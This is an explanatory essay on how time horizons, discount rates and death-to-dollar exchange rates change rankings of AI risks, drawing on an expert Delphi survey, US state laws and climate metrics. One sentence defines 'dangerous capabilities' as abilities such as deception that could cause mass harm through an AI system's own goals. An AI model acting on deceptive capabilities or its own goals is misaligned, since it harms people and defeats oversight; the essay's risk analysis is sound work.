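# Choosing time horizons and weights when comparing AI risks

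## What an aggregate harm metric is

An aggregate harm metric is a rule for combining several uncertain harms that occur at different times into one number. Climate negotiators use such metrics to compare greenhouse gases, and health economists use them to compare diseases. AI governance has no established equivalent, though anyone who has to divide a budget among AI risks needs one.

A regulator with money for one new programme might have three options. It could fight voice-cloning fraud, which takes people's savings today. It could fund screening for AI-designed pathogens, which may never appear but could kill millions if they do. Or it could try to stop AI surveillance from making some government impossible to remove, a harm that might begin decades from now and then never end. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts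 to rate 24 AI risks because resources are finite and somebody has to choose what comes first. A regulator that picks the fraud programme has made a judgement about how much a distant death matters relative to a present loss, even if nobody wrote it down.

The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term" risk, are a poor guide to that judgement. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) separates four things people mean by them: how advanced the AI systems are, when the impacts happen, how certain the impacts are, and how extreme they are. The labels seem to work for fraud because it is early, certain and moderate, but they work badly for an extreme harm that could happen next year.

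### From risk to expected harm

Standard safety definitions of risk combine the probability of harm with its severity. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act does this in almost the same words as an older product-safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that standard to AI, alongside a scheme Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, in which an analyst names a scenario, estimates how likely it is, and describes its consequences. Neither the definitions nor the scheme specifies how to combine probability with severity.

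The simplest way to aggregate harm is to multiply the probability of each possible event by its severity, then add up the products. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call the result expected risk in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. For example, a 30 percent chance of a harm of size 1,000, and otherwise no harm, gives an expected harm of 300. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) similarly define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time horizon, but their formula sums over outcomes and has no variable for time. Unless the measure of loss itself accounts for when harms occur, two equal harms within the horizon count the same whether they happen next month or much later.

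Multiplying probability by severity gives a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths the same score as ten certain deaths, because both equal ten expected deaths. Many people think the two cases differ. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats them differently, since it bans some practices because of how severely they affect rights, however small the probability. A plain expected-harm metric cannot reproduce that ordering unless the analyst assigns extra severity to extreme harms.

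Probability is also ambiguous until the event and the period are specified. Gasiola and colleagues contrast the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, and people hold a million conversations a year. The chance of at least one serious harm in the year is then about 63 percent, but a provider who wants a low score can quote the per-conversation figure. The expected number of serious harms in the year is one whichever probability is quoted, which is a decent reason to use expected harm per year rather than probabilities alone.

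For an event that can happen only once, analysts use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 1 percent a year gives a chance of about 5 percent over five years and about 39 percent over fifty, so "a 5 percent risk" means little without a stated period. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) over time.

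There is no track record from which to estimate how often the worst AI harms will occur. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed cases, may assign zero probability to an event that has never occurred, while a Bayesian starts from a prior belief and assigns it a probability above zero. The choice of approach can therefore determine whether a possible catastrophe counts toward the total.

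### The general formula

The harm path, written h(t), is the expected amount of harm in each year t after an action or event. It already contains the probabilities. If there is a 2 percent chance of a pathogen release in year 10, and the release would kill 50,000 people that year, it adds 1,000 expected deaths to h(10). The time weight, w(t), is the factor by which the analyst multiplies harm in year t before adding the years together. The metric is then:

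M = Σ w(t) × h(t), summed over the years t = 0, 1, 2, …

M is the sum of each year's expected harm multiplied by a weight that depends on how far off the year is. It has the same unit as h(t).

The formula has a precedent in climate science. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, gives a continuous version as a very general way to compare emissions, which multiplies the impact at each moment by a weighting function and adds up the results over time. That version subtracts a baseline, the path the world would have followed without the emission. An analyst who applies the formula to AI also needs to subtract a baseline, since the harm path of a new fraud tool includes only the fraud that the tool adds. The IPCC also warns that choosing an impact measure and choosing weights both involve value judgements.

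The two commonest weights are easy to write down. One gives full weight up to a time horizon H, the date after which harm counts for nothing:

w(t) = 1 for t up to H, and 0 afterwards

Global warming potential, the measure that the Kyoto Protocol adopted, uses a step weight. It adds up the warming effect of a pulse of gas up to a chosen horizon H, relative to the effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide. Kyoto set H at 100 years. Tol, Berntsen and colleagues, in *Metrics for aggregating the climate effects of different emissions*, show that global warming potential is a special case of a broader measure based on damage, and that the finite horizon is one of the assumptions that narrow it. A step weight is crude at the horizon, because with H at 100 it counts a harm in year 100 in full and ignores the same harm in year 101.

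The other common weight is exponential discounting:

w(t) = e^(−rt)

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight of later harm falls. At 3.5 percent a year, a harm twenty years off counts for about half as much as one today, and a harm a century off for about 3 percent. Government tables usually use 1/(1 + r)^t, which is nearly equal to the exponential at low rates. For year 30, the exponential gives 0.350, and the table in HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), the UK finance ministry's instructions for appraising public projects, gives 0.356.

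Discounting sets a time scale, as a horizon does, though it looks less arbitrary because it has no sudden cutoff. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical treatment of an ideal decision-making agent, points out that multiplying the agent's rewards by a factor γ for each period of delay introduces an arbitrary scale of 1/(1 − γ) periods. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, that scale is about thirty years, meaning that the weights on all future years add up to roughly thirty years at full weight.

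### What goes into a discount rate

People give later harms less weight for several reasons, and an analyst who confuses these reasons can easily count one twice. HM Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5 percent has three parts. Half a percentage point is pure time preference, which lowers the weight of later welfare only because it is later. Two points are a wealth effect, included because the Treasury expects consumption per head to grow by 2 percent a year and losing a pound hurts a richer person less. The remaining point is an allowance for catastrophic risk, meaning unpredictable disruptions that the appraisal leaves out. This allowance is a poor fit for AI, because the catastrophe may be what the analyst is appraising.

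The chance that a particular harm never occurs belongs in h(t), not in the discount rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, separate the two by writing present value as a fraction, with expected benefits minus expected costs on top and the discount rate underneath. They let the rate reflect one kind of risk, the extent to which a project's payoff rises and falls with the general wellbeing of society. But an event's own probability is already counted in the expected benefits and costs.

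If there is a 10 percent chance of a harm of 1,000 units in year 20, h(20) is 100. Without the catastrophic-risk allowance, discounting for pure time preference at 0.5 percent a year reduces this to about 90. If the harm is lost money, adding the wealth effect at 2 percent a year reduces it further, to about 61. Lost life stays at about 90, because an extra year of life is not worth less to people who have grown richer. HM Treasury drops the wealth effect for health for this reason and discounts health at 1.5 percent. An analyst who raised the rate because the harm "might not happen" would be counting the 10 percent probability twice.

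### When the event happens and how long its effects last

"Over the next five years" can limit which events are counted, or it can also limit which of their effects are counted. The occurrence window is the period in which a harmful event must happen to be counted. The consequence horizon is the period over which the analyst adds up a counted event's effects. Suppose an AI-enabled attack wrecks a country's land registry at the end of year four, causing 10 units of damage a year for fifty years. If five years is only the occurrence window, and the consequence horizon is fifty years, the attack counts for 500 units before any discounting. If the five-year limit also applies to the consequences, the same attack, with the same probability, counts for 10 units because only the first year of damage is included.

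Health statisticians have long had this problem. They measure disease in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, scaled by its severity. *Incidence, prevalence, and hybrid approaches to calculating disability-adjusted life years* (2012) describes a person who goes permanently blind in 2004 at age 30, with fifty years left to live. Blindness has a severity weight of 0.6 in this example. An incidence count assigns all the future loss to the year of the event, so 2004 gets 30 life years. A prevalence count assigns to each year the loss people live through that year, so a full year of blindness adds 0.6.

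According to the commentary, the choice between prevalence and incidence counts is mostly bookkeeping without discounting, because the totals eventually agree. With discounting, the totals can differ. Suppose that each year one condition causes a single year of disability in 100 people, at a severity weight of 0.5, and another causes fifty years of the same disability in two people. In a steady state, a prevalence count gives 50 life years annually for each condition. An incidence count with a 3 percent discount rate still gives 50 for the short condition but 25.9 for the long one.

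Incidence counts also leave out continuing harm from earlier events. If an epidemic blinded everyone last year and nobody falls ill this year, this year's count is zero. A register of new AI incidents would likewise leave out the harm to people still living under a surveillance system installed in an earlier year.

How much the consequence horizon matters depends on whether and how the harm fades. A flow harm lasts only as long as the activity that causes it. For example, losses from voice-cloning fraud stop mounting once the fraudsters stop calling. A stock-like harm depends on an accumulated total that may fade slowly or not at all, such as the mass of fabricated text and images that AI systems leave online. A non-decaying harm continues at full strength forever. An example would be an AI-backed dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

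*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) gives longer-lasting harms greater ethical weight because their effects accumulate. The formula above already includes this accumulation by adding up h(t) year by year. Multiplying a lasting harm's severity by a bonus for its duration would count the duration twice, unless the bonus represented something else, such as the loss of any chance to recover.

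### Weights between kinds of harm

So far h(t) has had a single unit. Real AI risks come in deaths, money and violated rights, and these do not add up until somebody sets exchange rates between them. Write h_k(t) for the path of harm of kind k, and v_k for the weight on one unit of that kind. Then:

M = Σ over t of w(t) × [Σ over k of v_k × h_k(t)]

The time weight sets how much a death in 2060 counts relative to a death this year, while the weight v_k sets how much a death counts relative to money lost in the same year. Choosing one does not determine the other, so an analyst who sets the discount rate to zero still has to decide how many euros of fraud equal one death, or one person denied a fair trial.

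Money is the usual common unit, and it works reasonably well for property. Gasiola and colleagues call it alien to freedom of expression, democracy and the rule of law. They report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, did not think it could put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do so. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country, but it would be hard to justify using that amount as the general price of a privacy violation.

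Gasiola and colleagues prefer to rank harms by how badly they interfere with rights, and suggest that analysts could infer the ranking from how courts balance one right against another. A ranking is enough to sort AI systems into classes, but not to calculate M, which is a sum. To add wrongful arrests and stolen deposits, analysts need to know how many stolen deposits equal one wrongful arrest, not just that the arrest is worse. Gasiola and colleagues also suggest adding coarse numerical scales to the ranking, which set that number by stipulation. Saeri and colleagues used such a scale, with more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion of losses both on its top step, and they concede that the anchors on a step might not be equivalent.

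One kind of weight can also replace the other. HM Treasury's separate, lower discount rate for health is a time weight that differs by kind of harm. Freeman and Groom recommend abolishing it and instead converting health into money each year, letting the value of health rise over time, and discounting everything at the common rate. They calculate that if the value rises by 2 percent a year, the change makes no material difference under the current guidance. The arithmetic supports this, since a unit of health thirty years ahead counts for 0.640 under the separate rate and for 0.645 with the rising value and the ordinary 3.5 percent rate. Either method works for a death in an AI catastrophe thirty years from now, as long as the analyst does not use both.

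## Time limits and exchange rates in current AI risk measures

Current measures of AI risk are mostly survey scales, legal triggers and company safety thresholds. None of those described here explicitly weights harm by when it occurs, but anyone who rates a risk still has to stop counting harm at some date. Most of these measures also pair a number of deaths with an amount of money.

### A survey of 24 risks over five years

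The survey by Saeri and colleagues covers the widest range of harms. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the other experts' answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, although 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Of the 272, 214 completed every round. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for opaque AI systems.

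For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, to show how likely each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. The scale covers ten areas of harm. In shortened form, four of them are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible | None to minor violations |
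| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Mostly or partly reversible | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term effects, endangered species | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Ecosystem collapse, irreversible habitat damage | Authoritarian takeover |
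| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Continental devastation or global ecological collapse | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

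Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are the five with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
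| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities of an AI system, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that push unsafe systems into use. With pragmatic mitigations, two risks not in the table also stayed above 10 percent: environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). None of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent.

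Adding these probabilities together would be a mistake. An AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons, so a sum would count some deaths twice. Saeri and colleagues also point out that they did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The figures may also be too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated the dangers they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which matters most to an expected-harm calculation.

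### Whether harm after 2030 counts

The study has a clear occurrence window, five years from September 2025, but no clear consequence horizon. In the supplement, Saeri and colleagues explain that a three-year window risked tying experts too closely to current capabilities, and that ten or fifteen years would have added a lot of uncertainty without clearly making the findings more useful. These reasons support limiting which events experts try to foresee. Neither the explanation nor the severity scale makes clear whether to count a death in 2032 from a pathogen that escaped in 2030.

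The wording of the study's results seems to leave that person out. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's public summary, gives the chance of catastrophic outcomes "by 2030", with more than a million deaths as one example. On a plain reading, the deaths have to happen by 2030. Some experts seem to have rated the risks that way. One expected biased AI to create disadvantages that "persist across the five-year period", and another doubted that anyone could keep the losses from AI misinformation below $100 billion in five years. A third, writing about discrimination, counted lives lost over the five years but money lost per year.

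The top level for democracy can't be judged only on harm up to 2030. Level 4 includes an authoritarian takeover, and level 5 includes authoritarian lock-in, meaning a regime that nobody can later remove. An expert who places a regime that seizes power in 2029 on level 5 is judging the decades after 2030. Level 5 may therefore combine deaths counted up to 2030 with a dictatorship counted without an end date. Saeri and colleagues give lock-in as their example of an anchor that might not match the others, since it could be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They don't attribute this to time, but counting consequences over different periods would produce that kind of gap.

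The result for environmental harm is also odd. By the definition in the environmental column, it means a 12 percent chance that AI causes continental devastation or global ecological collapse within five years, even with mitigations. It's hard to see how data centres could do that by 2030. Some of the experts may have counted later warming from carbon dioxide emitted before 2030, or they may have had the financial column in mind. With a few dozen raters, a handful of people who read the question differently could move the average.

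The financial column has a related problem with harms that accumulate over time. Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs $25 billion a year, reaching $100 billion after four years. The scale doesn't specify whether its $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe applies to one event, one year or the whole window, so it's unclear whether this fraud would count. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after pilot testers objected and because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. In doing so, they compared yearly losses with a threshold for a question about five years.

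One of the experts also asked what baseline to measure the harm against. Some formulas for estimating kidney function work less well for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths, or only those in excess of the deaths that would occur under the likely alternative, an expensive blood test that many of the same patients couldn't get. Experts who chose different baselines were rating different quantities.

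### Duration as a score

Most columns of the scale don't account for duration. A financial loss of $50 million gets the same level whether the victims recover in a year or never. The main exception is the environmental column, which grades damage from reversible, through partly reversible and long-term, to irreversible. This treats duration as an ordinal score, which ranks cases without specifying how far apart they are.

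For example, three harms might each do 10 units of damage a year, one for five years, one for fifty years and one forever. Without discounting, the totals are 50, 500 and infinity. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, they are about 46, 236 and 286. A rubric might score the three harms as 3, 4 and 5 whatever the discount rate. Those scores make the fifty-year harm look a third worse than the five-year harm, when it is about five times as bad with discounting and ten times as bad without it.

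The environmental column also combines duration with size. Level 4 gives the extinction of species as an example of irreversible habitat damage, so a strict reader could put the loss of one obscure beetle species there, on the same level as several hundred thousand human deaths. Damage to a whole coastline that clears up in ten years might get level 2. Once an expert has merged size and duration into one number, nobody can apply a time weight to it, because the number doesn't show how much harm falls in each year. Asking experts separately for the harm in a typical year and the number of years would take more of their time, but it would keep a rough harm path.

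Averaging the severity levels can also hide large differences in expected loss. False information and dangerous capabilities have almost the same mean severity, 3.44 and 3.49, although the experts thought catastrophe much more likely from dangerous capabilities. A mean treats each step between levels as equally large, but the lower limit for financial loss rises a hundredfold from level 3 to level 4 and a thousandfold from level 4 to level 5. A risk with an even chance of level 3 or level 4 has a mean severity of 3.5, and so does a risk with a 75 percent chance of level 3 and a 25 percent chance of level 5. At the lower limits, the first has an expected loss of about $50 million and the second about $25 billion.

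Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years, without using a severity scale. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in these choices and twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields, or giving weight to things the scale doesn't capture. A slow, lasting loss of people's ability to manage without AI could be one of those things, though we can't tell from the data.

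### How many dollars for a death

A scale that puts deaths and dollars on the same level suggests an exchange rate between them. The lower limits of the catastrophic level are a million deaths and $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death.

Some laws also pair a number of casualties with a dollar amount. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Treating these thresholds as equivalent implies $20 million per person, whether killed or seriously injured, which is 200 times the Delphi figure.

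Saeri and colleagues use a question on the forecasting site Metaculus as a rough check on their results. The question sets an even higher threshold of a thousand deaths or a $200 billion loss caused by AI.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi scale, bottom of level 3 | 1 casualty | $1 million | $1 million |
| Delphi scale, top of level 4 | 1 million deaths | $10 billion | $10,000 |
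| Delphi scale, bottom of level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |

The Delphi scale has no consistent exchange rate between harms and money. At a million deaths, the implied price of a death jumps from $10,000 to $100,000 because the scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. When Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic financial threshold after the pilot, they multiplied the implied price of a death by ten, although their reason was the size of current financial losses, not the value of a life. The implied price of a privacy breach also varies. The top of level 2 pairs a breach of 1,000 people's data with $1 million, or $1,000 a person, while the top of level 3 pairs a breach of a million people's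 data with $100 million, or $100 a person. The €400 that the EU court awarded in *Bindl* falls between the two.

None of these figures is a stated exchange rate. A legislature that writes "50 people or $1 billion" has decided that either is enough to trigger the law. It may have chosen each number separately, for instance because each marks the point at which an accident becomes a national emergency, without asking whether the two are equally bad. The law also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property reaches 90 percent of both limits but crosses neither. An aggregate harm metric that used the two limits as its weights would score the same incident at 1.8 times the trigger.

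If an analyst borrows one of these rates anyway, the choice of rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose an AI failure in a rail network would kill 1,000 people, and an AI-enabled cyberattack would destroy $5 billion of property. At $100,000 a death, the rail failure counts as $100 million of damage, and the cyberattack is fifty times worse. At $20 million a death, the rail failure counts as $20 billion and is four times worse than the cyberattack. On the Delphi scale itself, the two events tie at level 4.

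Government agencies deliberately set exchange rates between dollars and deaths. The US Department of Transportation publishes a value of a statistical life, the amount worth spending on many small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Anterola and colleagues mention it as a possible way to convert between dollars and casualties, but they decline to use it for biological risks because it would add a number that people could reasonably contest.

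### Harm per year and harm per incident

Analysts who use CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju's framework, choose the time horizon over which they measure risk. Anterola and colleagues use a one-year horizon. They want thresholds that would let outsiders compare AI companies' safety policies, and they propose stating the thresholds for misuse as expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success.

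For phishing, for example, the researchers assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. A highly capable model adds 20 percent, or 16 million attempts, of which 12 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. That gives $19.2 billion a year. Across ten types of attack, the total is $67.9 billion a year for a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, if anyone could use it through a public interface. These inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, fitted to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, which has a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They leave out any help AI gives defenders.

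Anterola and colleagues then compare this total with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. They note that the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a sum over a year. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes. For example, 100,000 successful phishing attacks of $10,000 each add up to $1 billion, but no single attack comes close to the legal threshold. A model could therefore cause far more than $1 billion in harm a year without ever causing what the law defines as a catastrophe. Conversely, a 1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion incident has an expected cost of only $200 million a year, although the incident would be twenty times the legal threshold.

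Using a one-year period also affects the answer. To get below $1 billion a year, a company's safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5 percent of what it would be with public access. A limit of $1 billion a month would require a cut to only 18 percent, and a limit of $1 billion over five years would require a cut to 0.3 percent. A figure for a single incident can't be used to decide which period is right, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own use of it as an order-of-magnitude reference.

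Their formula has an occurrence window of one year but no stated consequence horizon. It gives the harm from each successful attack as a single number, without saying how long the victim keeps losing money. The outside estimate behind the $500 billion excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because they are hard to measure. These losses can also continue for years, so excluding them probably makes lasting harms look smaller than they are.

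A yearly rate also leaves out how long a danger will last. Anterola and colleagues assume that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run) would double the yearly harm compared with a public interface, from $67.9 billion to $135.8 billion. A company can shut down an interface but can't recall copied weights. If it closed the interface after two years, while people used the released weights for ten, and the yearly harm stayed constant, the released weights would do ten times as much harm in total, not twice as much. The ratio might be much lower, because defences would improve and the model would become outdated, but it can't be calculated from the yearly figures alone.

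For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties instead of dollars. They don't give a number for expected harm, because there have been too few sophisticated attacks to estimate how often they would happen or how many people they would hurt. They argue that expected harm is now a common measure for both domains, since they can compare cyber harm with the $1 billion limit in SB 53 and biological harm with its limit of 50 people. This works only if $1 billion in damage and 50 casualties are equally bad. That assumption brings back the exchange rate of $20 million per casualty, even though they counted casualties to avoid a disputed conversion.

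The paper treats the automation of AI research differently from the other two dangers because it can't tie automation to any one kind of harm. Its proposed threshold is AI progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, as measured by an index of benchmark scores. The paper does make an explicit trade between intensity and duration. It interprets Anthropic's threshold as twice the normal rate of progress for a year, and OpenAI's as five times the normal rate for three months, and treats the two as equivalent because each produces twelve months of extra progress. But no exchange rate converts that progress into deaths or dollars. A company could use the thresholds for all three dangers to decide when to add safeguards, but they would not show which danger deserves more of its budget.

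### Forecasts for more than one date

A probability for a single five-year window gives no information about later years. Forecasts for several dates can help, because subtracting the chance of an event by 2030 from its chance by 2100 gives the chance that it happens in between. Saeri and colleagues cite such forecasts, published in 2023, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters there gave roughly a 3 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. For AI catastrophes by 2030, Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

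The 2030 estimates are far below the 21.5 percent that the Delphi experts gave to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. Much of the gap could come from the definitions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study set the threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or another harm at its top level of severity. The groups also differed, since everyone on the Delphi panel was an AI risk specialist. Saeri and colleagues therefore consider the comparison difficult, and the gap does not show that expected harm rose sixtyfold between 2023 and 2025.

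Even so, the tournament figures give a rough idea of how much a five-year window leaves out. Human extinction would also count as a catastrophe, so its chance by 2030 should be no higher than the 0.35 percent forecast for catastrophe. If the same forecasters gave both numbers, at most a little over a tenth of the 3 percent extinction risk falls before the end of 2030, and the rest comes later. To build a proper harm path, an analyst would need the same people to forecast the same event for both dates, and would still have to decide how to spread the remaining risk over the seventy years between them.

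## How the horizon and the discount rate change the ranking

An analyst with a complete harm path for every risk still has to choose the time weight, and that choice alone can change which risk ranks first. The three harms below and their units are invented.

- Harm A is AI-enabled fraud. It costs 10 units a year for ten years and then stops.
- Harm B is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe in year 30. The catastrophe would cost 20,000 units, so the expected cost is 400.
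- Harm C is a damaged institution, such as a court system that people no longer trust. It costs 3 units a year for ever.

Harms A and C run continuously through each year, so the totals here come from an integral instead of a yearly sum. A five-year horizon therefore covers exactly five years of fraud.

### A horizon without discounting

With full weight up to a horizon of H years and none afterwards, the totals are:

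A = 10 × H, up to a maximum of 100

B = 0 if H is less than 30, and 400 otherwise

C = 3 × H

| Horizon | A (fraud) | B (catastrophe) | C (institution) | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 | 0 | 15 | A, C, B |
| 20 years | 100 | 0 | 60 | A, C, B |
| 50 years | 100 | 400 | 150 | B, C, A |
| 200 years | 100 | 400 | 600 | C, B, A |

Each harm ranks first at some horizon. The fraud ranks first at 5 and 20 years because it does all its damage early. Its total doesn't change after year 10, but it ranks last at 50 years because the catastrophe is counted at full size from year 30 and the damaged institution's total has slowly grown past 100 units. The institution's total passes the catastrophe's in about year 133 and remains the largest at all longer horizons.

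B jumps because a step weight cuts off suddenly. The jump is awkward because no forecaster can date an AI catastrophe to within a year or two.

### A discount rate without a horizon

With exponential discounting at rate r and no cutoff, the totals are:

A = 10 × (1 − e^(−10r)) / r

B = 400 × e^(−30r)

C = 3 / r

The formula for B is the simplest because it applies one weight to one date. For C, the loss of 3 a year continues forever, but the weights shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. The formula for A takes the total for an endless loss of 10 a year and subtracts the part that falls after year 10.

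| Discount rate | A (fraud) | B (catastrophe) | C (institution) | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 | 296 | 300 | C, B, A |
| 3 percent | 86 | 163 | 100 | B, C, A |
| 7 percent | 72 | 49 | 43 | A, B, C |

At a discount rate of 1 percent, the catastrophe (B) and C are practically tied, but only because 222 of C's 300 units come after year 30. At 3 percent, only 41 of C's 100 units come after year 30, and the catastrophe is clearly ahead. Raising the rate from 1 to 7 percent reduces the fraud's total by about a quarter and the other two totals by more than four fifths, so the fraud ranks first at 7 percent.

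Harm C ranks above B at very low discount rates because it continues indefinitely, and at very high ones because it starts today. B, a catastrophe with a fixed date, ranks above C only at rates in between. At 10 percent, for example, the totals are 63, 20 and 30, so C is ahead of B again.

These rates are all within the range of real disagreement. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (2013) compares the rates that two economists, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, have used for climate change. At Stern's 1.4 percent, a loss a century away keeps 25 percent of its value. Nordhaus has argued for 4 percent, at which it keeps 2 percent, and at other times for rates as high as 6 percent, at which it keeps 0.3 percent. If harm B came in year 100 instead of year 30, its 400 units would count as 99, 7 or 1 at these three rates.

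Xu, Akinci and McComb (2026), in *Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization*, found a similar reversal when they compared AI tools by the carbon emissions they save. One of their stylised tools controls a building's heating and cooling and saves 7.5 tonnes a year from the start. Another predicts equipment faults and saves 12.5 tonnes a year, but only from year 5. After subtracting the emissions from training and running the AI, fault prediction saves slightly more over ten years, at 67 tonnes compared with 65. With a 3 percent discount rate, heating control ranks first, at 54.7 discounted tonnes compared with 52.6.

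That result also depends on the ten-year horizon. If both tools ran for an eleventh year, fault prediction would be ahead again even at 3 percent, by about 61 to 60. Fault prediction also ranks first at 3 percent over ten years if the tools are compared by tonnes saved per tonne the AI emits instead of by net tonnes.

### Why a cutoff can't replace a discount rate

People sometimes treat a horizon as a discount rate in simpler form. For harm C this works perfectly. A discount rate of r gives a total of 3/r, and so does an undiscounted count over 1/r years. The matching horizons are 100 years for 1 percent, about 33 for 3 percent and about 14 for 7 percent. The match fails for the other two harms:

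| Time weight | A (fraud) | B (catastrophe) | C (institution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 95 | 296 | 300 |
| 100-year horizon | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| 3 percent a year | 86 | 163 | 100 |
| 33-year horizon | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 7 percent a year | 72 | 49 | 43 |
| 14-year horizon | 100 | 0 | 43 |

Replacing a 1 percent discount rate with a 100-year horizon would move the catastrophe from just behind the institution to well ahead of it. Replacing a 7 percent rate with a 14-year horizon would remove the catastrophe from the comparison.

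The horizon that gives the same total as a 3 percent discount rate depends on the harm path. It is 8.6 years for the fraud and 33 years for the institution. No horizon gives the catastrophe's discounted total of 163 units, because any cutoff counts either none of its harm or all 400 units.

The two weights also behave differently over time. Suppose a regulator repeats its assessment every year, always looking 20 years ahead. Harm B counts for nothing for ten years and then for 400 units, although nobody has learned anything new about it. With a 3 percent discount rate, B would rise smoothly from 163 to about 220 over the same ten years.

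Climate researchers have studied this question in detail because of global warming potential. As Tol and colleagues note, that measure has a time horizon but a discount rate of zero. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, calculated the discounted damage from a pulse of methane and from the same mass of carbon dioxide. They then found the horizon at which global warming potential gives the same ratio between the two gases. The usual 100-year horizon matched a discount rate of 3.3 percent, and half of their 972 combinations of assumptions gave a rate between 2.7 and 4.1 percent. A 20-year horizon matched 12.6 percent, which they describe as higher than any rate in published climate analyses.

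Mallapragada and Mignone (2019), in *A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics*, derived the relationship differently and got a discount rate of about 3 percent for a 100-year horizon and 7 percent or more for a 20-year horizon. The two studies agree well at 100 years but less well at 20.

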